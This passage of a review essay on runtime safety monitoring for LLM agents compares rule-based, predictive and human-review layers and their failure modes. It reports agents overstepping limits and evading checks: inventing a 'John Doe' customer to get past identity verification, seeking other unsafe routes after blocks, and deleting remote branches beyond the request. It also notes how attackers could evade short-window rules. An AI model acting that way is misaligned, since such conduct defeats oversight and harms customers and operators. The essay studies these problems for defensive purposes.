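| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27% | 6% |

The range is wide enough that rules that stop most attacks on one model may stop few on another, so a company has good reason to test a set of rules on the model it plans to use. The calculated ceilings are less reliable, because Zhang took the attack patterns from runs that the monitor had missed, and these may differ from attacks in general. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash also conflict. The seven largest groups contain 54 of the 135 missed attacks, or 40%, so eight well-chosen rules could cover more than the stated ceiling of 27%.

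Zhang also derived new rules from attacks on Gemini itself, and these caught no more attacks than the old ones. The limit can't explain this result, because the old rules caught only 6% of attacks, well below the limit. The paper nevertheless presents the result as confirmation of the limit.

The argument's main weakness is its assumption that each rule covers only one pattern. This may be roughly true of narrow rules learned from recorded attacks. Zhang's rules also apply only five steps ahead, so an attacker could probably avoid them by waiting. But the two-state automaton covers every sequence in which a confidential read comes before an outside email, however many steps separate them. The rule about unknown payees could also cover several of the patterns that Zhang counts separately, since at least two of them end in a transfer or a scheduled payment.

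It may be better to write rules about the harmful action and the conditions that make it harmful, because attackers can vary the steps leading up to a payment much more easily than they can avoid the payment itself. Some harms have no clear final action, and Zhang recommends a probabilistic or neural monitor when attacks are too varied for fixed rules. ProbGuard, which uses a learned Markov chain, is a probabilistic monitor.

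Zhang proposes estimating this variety before deployment by measuring the entropy of about 50 attacks on the new model. Entropy is zero when every attack follows the same pattern and rises as attacks spread across more patterns. The rules should catch more than half of attacks when entropy is below 0.5 bits, and less than a fifth when it is above 2 bits. These thresholds come from the same eight models, so they still need testing on others. They also seem unlikely to apply to broad rules.

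### Why one rule language may not be enough

Different rules may need different languages and different information. Ferrando gives the example of an agent that responds to computer incidents and needs recent approval and a recent system backup before it makes a risky repair. Temporal logic suits this rule because it concerns the order and age of events. Before the agent sends a report, the destination also has to be checked and the text searched for secret keys, which is easier to do with an ordinary program.

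Ferrando built AgenticRV, a system that lets both kinds of monitor check the same agent. Each monitor receives only the information it needs, so the temporal monitor gets a record of approvals and backups without the text of the report, and the program gets the text without any history. AgenticRV translates their results into a common form and blocks the action if either monitor rejects it.

In a test with seven scripted sequences of actions, the agent made six unsafe requests. All six went through without a monitor, two went through with either monitor alone, and none went through with both. None of these setups blocked any of the 28 safe requests. In one sequence, a report contained a secret but was labelled as containing none. The temporal monitor relied on the label and allowed the report, while the program found the secret in the text.

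Ferrando chose the requests and the rules together, and no language model chose the actions in this test. The result therefore shows that combining the monitors can make up for information that each one lacks, but not how many unsafe actions they would stop in ordinary use.

A second test shows that a rule can fail when the monitor's input is incomplete. The rule required approval for an incident before the agent could send a report about it. When Ferrando removed the incident numbers from the temporal monitor's input, approval for one incident allowed a report about another. When the monitor received only the reporting tool's events, it had no record of any approval and blocked both legitimate reports.

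Removing even irrelevant events from the record can change a rule's meaning. The first test required approval within the last six recorded steps. If someone filtered out routine diagnostic steps to save space, an approval from ten steps ago might appear only five steps old, and the monitor would accept it. A company that changes what its agent records should therefore retest its rules, even if the rules haven't changed.

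## Combining rules, predictions and human review

An agent poses several kinds of risk, and no single mechanism suits them all. Most companies will need a mix of permissions, hard rules, predictive monitors and human reviewers, and will have to decide which should handle each risk.

### Assigning risks to mechanisms

Four questions help with that decision:

- Can someone write down the forbidden event exactly?
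- Can the company check every route to it?
- Can anyone undo it?
- Does harm build up before any single forbidden act?

If the company can define the event and check every route to it, a program can block it. If the company can't check some routes, it is safer to remove the permission or data the agent would need. If nobody can define the event exactly, a language model or a person has to judge each case. They must do this before the action if the harm would be permanent, but can do it afterwards if the harm would be easy to repair. Prediction is most useful when harm builds up over several steps, because the earlier steps then contain some warning.

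Suppose the customer-feedback agent can now also edit the customer database and reply to customers.

| Risk | Exact definition? | Every route checkable? | Can be undone? | Builds up? | Mechanism and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending credentials out | Yes for known passwords and keys, no for disguised copies | Rarely | The company can cancel a key, but not undo its use | Seldom | Permissions: an agent that never holds a key can't send it. A rule also blocks messages containing known keys. |
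| Deleting records | Yes | Yes, if the database itself refuses | Only with a backup | Seldom | Hard rule: deletion is a definite act. A person approves any permanent deletion. |
| Leaking personal data in a summary | No | Yes, if all messages pass one check | No | Yes, once the agent reads the file | Prediction, then review: the early steps give warning, but someone has to judge the text. |
| Slow widening of access | Each grant, but not "too much" | Yes, if one system issues all grants | The company can withdraw access, but not undo its use | Yes, over many runs | Expiry dates and a cumulative monitor: each grant may look reasonable. A person reviews the total. |
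| Misleading a customer | Only for facts such as prices | Yes, if replies use one channel | Partly, with a correction | Sometimes | Review: the meaning depends on context. A rule can check prices against the database. |

A single risk, such as deletion, may need both a rule and human review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that was asked to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program) and tried to delete branches on a remote server. A rule can recognise the deletion, but only the user knows whether the request covered those branches.

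People often widen an agent's access themselves by adding permissions one at a time for convenience. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing permission for some kind of shell command. Many of these permissions allowed any Python script, which is almost as broad as allowing everything. The share of users with such permissions was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

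### Responding to an alarm

The company also has to choose what happens when a mechanism raises an alarm.

| Response | Delay | If the alarm was false | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the action | Milliseconds for a coded rule, often seconds for a language model | The agent can propose something else | Continues without that action |
| Re-prompt the agent with a warning | Usually one more model call | The agent can carry on | Usually continues, with no guarantee of safety |
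| Ask a person | Often minutes or hours | The person approves the action | Waits for an answer |
| Pause the run | Until someone resumes it | The run continues, unless a login or deadline has expired | Everything waits |
| Stop the run | None | Someone has to start again | Fails, and may leave changes half finished |

These responses work well in sequence. When Claude Code's automatic check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system asks a person. If nobody is available, it ends the run. A false alarm therefore usually leads to just one retry, while an agent that keeps trying to reach a forbidden result soon has to stop.

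Re-prompting preserved far more completed tasks than stopping in ProbGuard's household test, but even a mild intervention can derail an agent. Vasudev and colleagues give a formula for the effect on task success:

change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d.

Suppose an agent would fail a share p of its tasks without intervention, and intervening rescues a share r of those failures but disrupts a share d of the successes. Intervening then raises the success rate only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot with a household agent, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervening would help only if the agent was failing more than 82% of its tasks, and it was failing 89%. In the same study, the agent whose success rate collapsed did about as badly whether the system undid its last action or only added a warning. The formula doesn't count prevented violations, which may justify completing fewer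 tasks.

Some alarms come after the harm, when the only options are to contain and repair it. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) built a system that checks for harm after a tool call, guides the agent through repairs, ends the task and writes a rule against similar plans. AIR detected and repaired the harm in all 14 runs in which a coding agent copied sensitive files to an unprotected folder. It also detected all 25 runs in which the agent posted sensitive files online and all 8 in which it deleted them, but it could not repair the harm. For coding agents, detection took about 7 seconds on average and the response about 11, but even a fast response cannot replace a check before an irreversible action. The researchers wrote AIR's rules from the benchmarks' own risk categories, so the high detection rates are weak evidence that it would detect harms nobody foresaw.

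### The verifier tax

Blocking unsafe actions doesn't ensure the agent finishes its task safely. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a study in which enforcement stopped up to 94% of individually unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two fairly small open models on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. It ran each task three times with an agent that acted directly, and three times with a planner and a verifier that checked every proposed action against the company's policy. A third design had a verifier without the policy. The verifier was the same language model with a different prompt, so its checks were not formal enforcement. After three rejections in one turn, the system let the last proposal through, although this happened in under 1.5% of runs.

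A script then searched the records for violations, such as changing a booking without checking the customer's identity or using an invented customer number.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
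| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was already between 0% and 2.6% without the verifier, and it didn't fall in any of the four comparisons. These figures therefore don't support the survey's claim that enforcement reduces safe completion. The survey gives the claim its lowest certainty rating, partly because nobody has replicated the study.

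The survey attributes the result to blocked agents looking for other unsafe routes, mainly by inventing customer details to get past identity checks. However, the agent in the study's main example had no verifier, so it was getting around the company's identity check rather than reacting to a blocked action. When a simulated customer hesitated to share personal information, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. Sah and colleagues report that the tool accepted this and the agent completed the task.

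The verifier was also poorly suited to stopping this behaviour, because it was instructed to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity. This probably explains how it intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's unsafe proposals on retail tasks even though the audit found invented or unsupported details in 93.7% of that model's retail runs, as the two figures seem to count different things.

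OpenAI's incidents showed that agents sometimes respond to a block by finding another unsafe route, but this study is weak evidence of how often that happens. Runs succeeded 21.3% of the time with neither a verifier rejection nor a tool error, 18.7% with only a rejection, and 7.7% with both, so tool errors may explain some of the failures. The reported near-zero recovery rate after safety rejections in retail comes from only three rejections for GPT-OSS-20B.

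The design with the planner and the policy verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the agent alone, though some of the extra tokens went to planning.

### The case for enforcement

Blocking a leak prevents harm even if the task fails. If the harm would be serious and permanent, preventing it may be reason enough to enforce a rule. Better enforcement can also help the agent complete more tasks.

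In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) checked an agent's actions with code instead of a language model. The agent handled airline bookings in τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, where the tools will carry out a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. Without the checks, 78% of the failures left the database wrong but produced no error message. The four coded checks read the database before each change and blocked the change if it broke a rule.

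With GPT-4o mini, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. On the 26 tasks where a check blocked something, the rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

Nearly all the gain with GPT-4o mini came from one check, which decided whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. All 161 of its blocks were correct. Another check had a precision of only 5%, so a company should measure each rule separately and remove those that mostly block legitimate work.

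This result doesn't contradict the verifier-tax study, because Reddy and colleagues counted a run as successful if the database was right at the end. An agent could have broken a rule along the way, for example by inventing a name for a lookup.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) comes closer to measuring safe completion. Its system, Agent-C, applies rules while the model is generating an action and makes the model backtrack if the action would break one. With Agent-C, Qwen3-32B completed 53.3% of retail tasks while obeying the policy, compared with 25.5% without restrictions. Agent-C's actions always conformed to the written rules. This result comes from one favourable combination of model and benchmark, but it shows that enforcement need not reduce safe completion.

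### Changing the task or its permissions

Reddy and colleagues found little benefit from their checks in a retail setting where the tools already refused forbidden changes. This suggests building rules into the tools where possible. If a cancellation tool checks eligibility, no agent can use it to enter an ineligible cancellation in the database, and the agent can see from the error message what went wrong.

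A company could deal with invented identities in a similar way. If customers log in before the conversation starts, the system can fill in the customer number in every tool call, so the agent can't invent one. Where that isn't possible, Sah and colleagues propose rejecting any identifier that didn't come from an earlier tool result. They haven't tested this rule, and it would need an exception for details that the customer supplies.

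The task also needs an acceptable ending for cases where the agent can't do what the customer wants. In one of the verifier-tax runs, a customer demanded a refund and claimed to have booked ten hours earlier, but the record showed the booking was more than a day old. The verifier blocked the refund, and the agent explained the policy and passed the customer to a human colleague. The benchmark counted this as a success, but if it had counted only refunds issued, the agent would have had no safe way to succeed.

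### The order of the layers

Permissions should come first, because they limit what the agent can attempt. Hard rules then check the actions that remain possible. A predictive monitor handles risks that can't be written as rules, and people review the few cases that still need judgement. The survey suggests a similar combination, with predictions for early warning and hard blocks for severe violations that the system can identify confidently.

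An early layer can make the system less safe if its approval lets an action skip later layers. In Claude Code, permission rules run before the automatic check, so a standing permission for any Python script would let nearly every dangerous command through unexamined. Anthropic therefore suspends such broad permissions while the automatic check is on. Likewise, a low risk score from a predictive monitor should never override a hard rule, though a high score could require human approval for an action the rules allow.

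Human review comes last because reviewers have limited attention, even without false alarms. Claude Code users approved 97% of requests to perform individual actions, but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Most of the individual requests were probably safe, so these rates don't measure how carefully people read. Still, asking a reviewer about one plan may be a better use of their time than asking about dozens of single commands.

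Anthropic also tested reviewers by replacing one request in each of 1,053 paid testers' coding sessions with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

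### Errors that the layers share

If one layer misses 10% of violations and another also misses 10%, it is tempting to conclude that only 1% will get past both. That is true only if their mistakes are independent. The general formula is

share missed by both = (share missed by the first) × (share of those that the second also misses).

Suppose both layers read the same trace, and 8% of violations leave no sign in it. Both layers will miss those violations, so even if their other mistakes are independent, about 8% of all violations will get past both. That is eight times the estimate from multiplying the two layers' miss rates.

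Anthropic's experiment allows a rough test of independence. These counts follow from the published totals:

| | Automatic check blocked | Automatic check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers' mistakes were independent of the automatic check's, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, but they refused six. Together, the two layers would have missed 110 commands, so human review would have added very little to the automatic check. The difference between 16 and six is larger than chance would easily explain if the sessions were independent, but Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. A few confusing commands that appeared in many sessions could account for much of this difference.

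Shared labels can have the same effect. DreamGuard learned from SafetyDrift's labels, so the two monitors could miss the same kinds of leak. A company that used both would not discover this by testing them with those labels.

How layers are combined affects both false alarms and missed violations. In Claude Code, a fast filter examines each action that reaches the automatic check, and a slower check re-examines only what the filter flags. The system blocks an action only if both flag it. Adding the slower check reduced the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls, but raised the share of missed violations from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions. If either layer could block an action alone, the system would miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms.

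Layers are less likely to make the same mistakes if they use different information. Anthropic gives its automatic check the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Text on a malicious web page therefore can't reach the check directly, and the agent's explanations can't lead it to approve an action. A separate program scans the tool results for malicious instructions. Because the automatic check doesn't see the tool results, it can't determine whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up.

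Layers that use different inputs can still make the same errors. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the automatic check identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A person reading the same vague request might make the same mistake. The company should therefore run planted violations through all the layers together, have them labelled by someone who didn't help build any of the layers, and count how many violations every layer misses.
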